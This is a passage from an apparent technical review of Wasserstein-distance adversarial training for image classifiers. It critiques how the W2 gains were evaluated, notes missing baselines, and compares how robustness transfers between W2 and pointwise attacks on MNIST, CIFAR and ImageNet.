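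The size of the $W_2$ gains is doubtful because they were measured with the same kind of attack used in training. That attack left Wang's network with 52.1% accuracy before fine-tuning, while the two-stage attack left it with 34.7%. This 17-point gap is larger than any gain in the table. The networks may have learned to resist this particular search, as the MNIST network trained on weak pixel-mass attacks apparently did. Le and colleagues did not test the fine-tuned networks, which would have checked this.

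Bai and colleagues also did not compare their method with 20 more epochs of pointwise training, so it's unclear how much of the TRADES network's improvement came from the $W_2$ attack and how much from additional training.

### Transfer between the two attacks

Pointwise training gives substantial protection against $W_2$ attacks. Among the CIFAR-10 networks in the table of equal radii, $W_2$ accuracy is between 45% and 62% of pointwise accuracy, compared with zero for the ordinarily trained network. The ratio is about 39% on ImageNet and 24% on CIFAR-100. More training data seems to help at least as much as switching to a $W_2$ attack during training. Cui's network scored 53.2% under the gradient $W_2$ attack before any fine-tuning, while the TRADES network reached only 50.5% after training against that attack. This comparison is rough because the networks also differ in other ways.

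A proven $W_2$ accuracy of 50% would guarantee at least 50% accuracy against pointwise attacks of the same radius and norm. The experiments don't provide such a guarantee, because the measured $W_2$ accuracies are only upper bounds on the true ones.

The measured transfer to pointwise attacks is small, ranging from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 3. WRM did best under small pointwise attacks on MNIST, but MNIST is a much easier dataset and the network was small. For users who need both kinds of robustness, Bai and colleagues suggest training from scratch on the sum of the clean loss, a $W_2$ term and a pointwise term. They left this untested because of the computation it would take.
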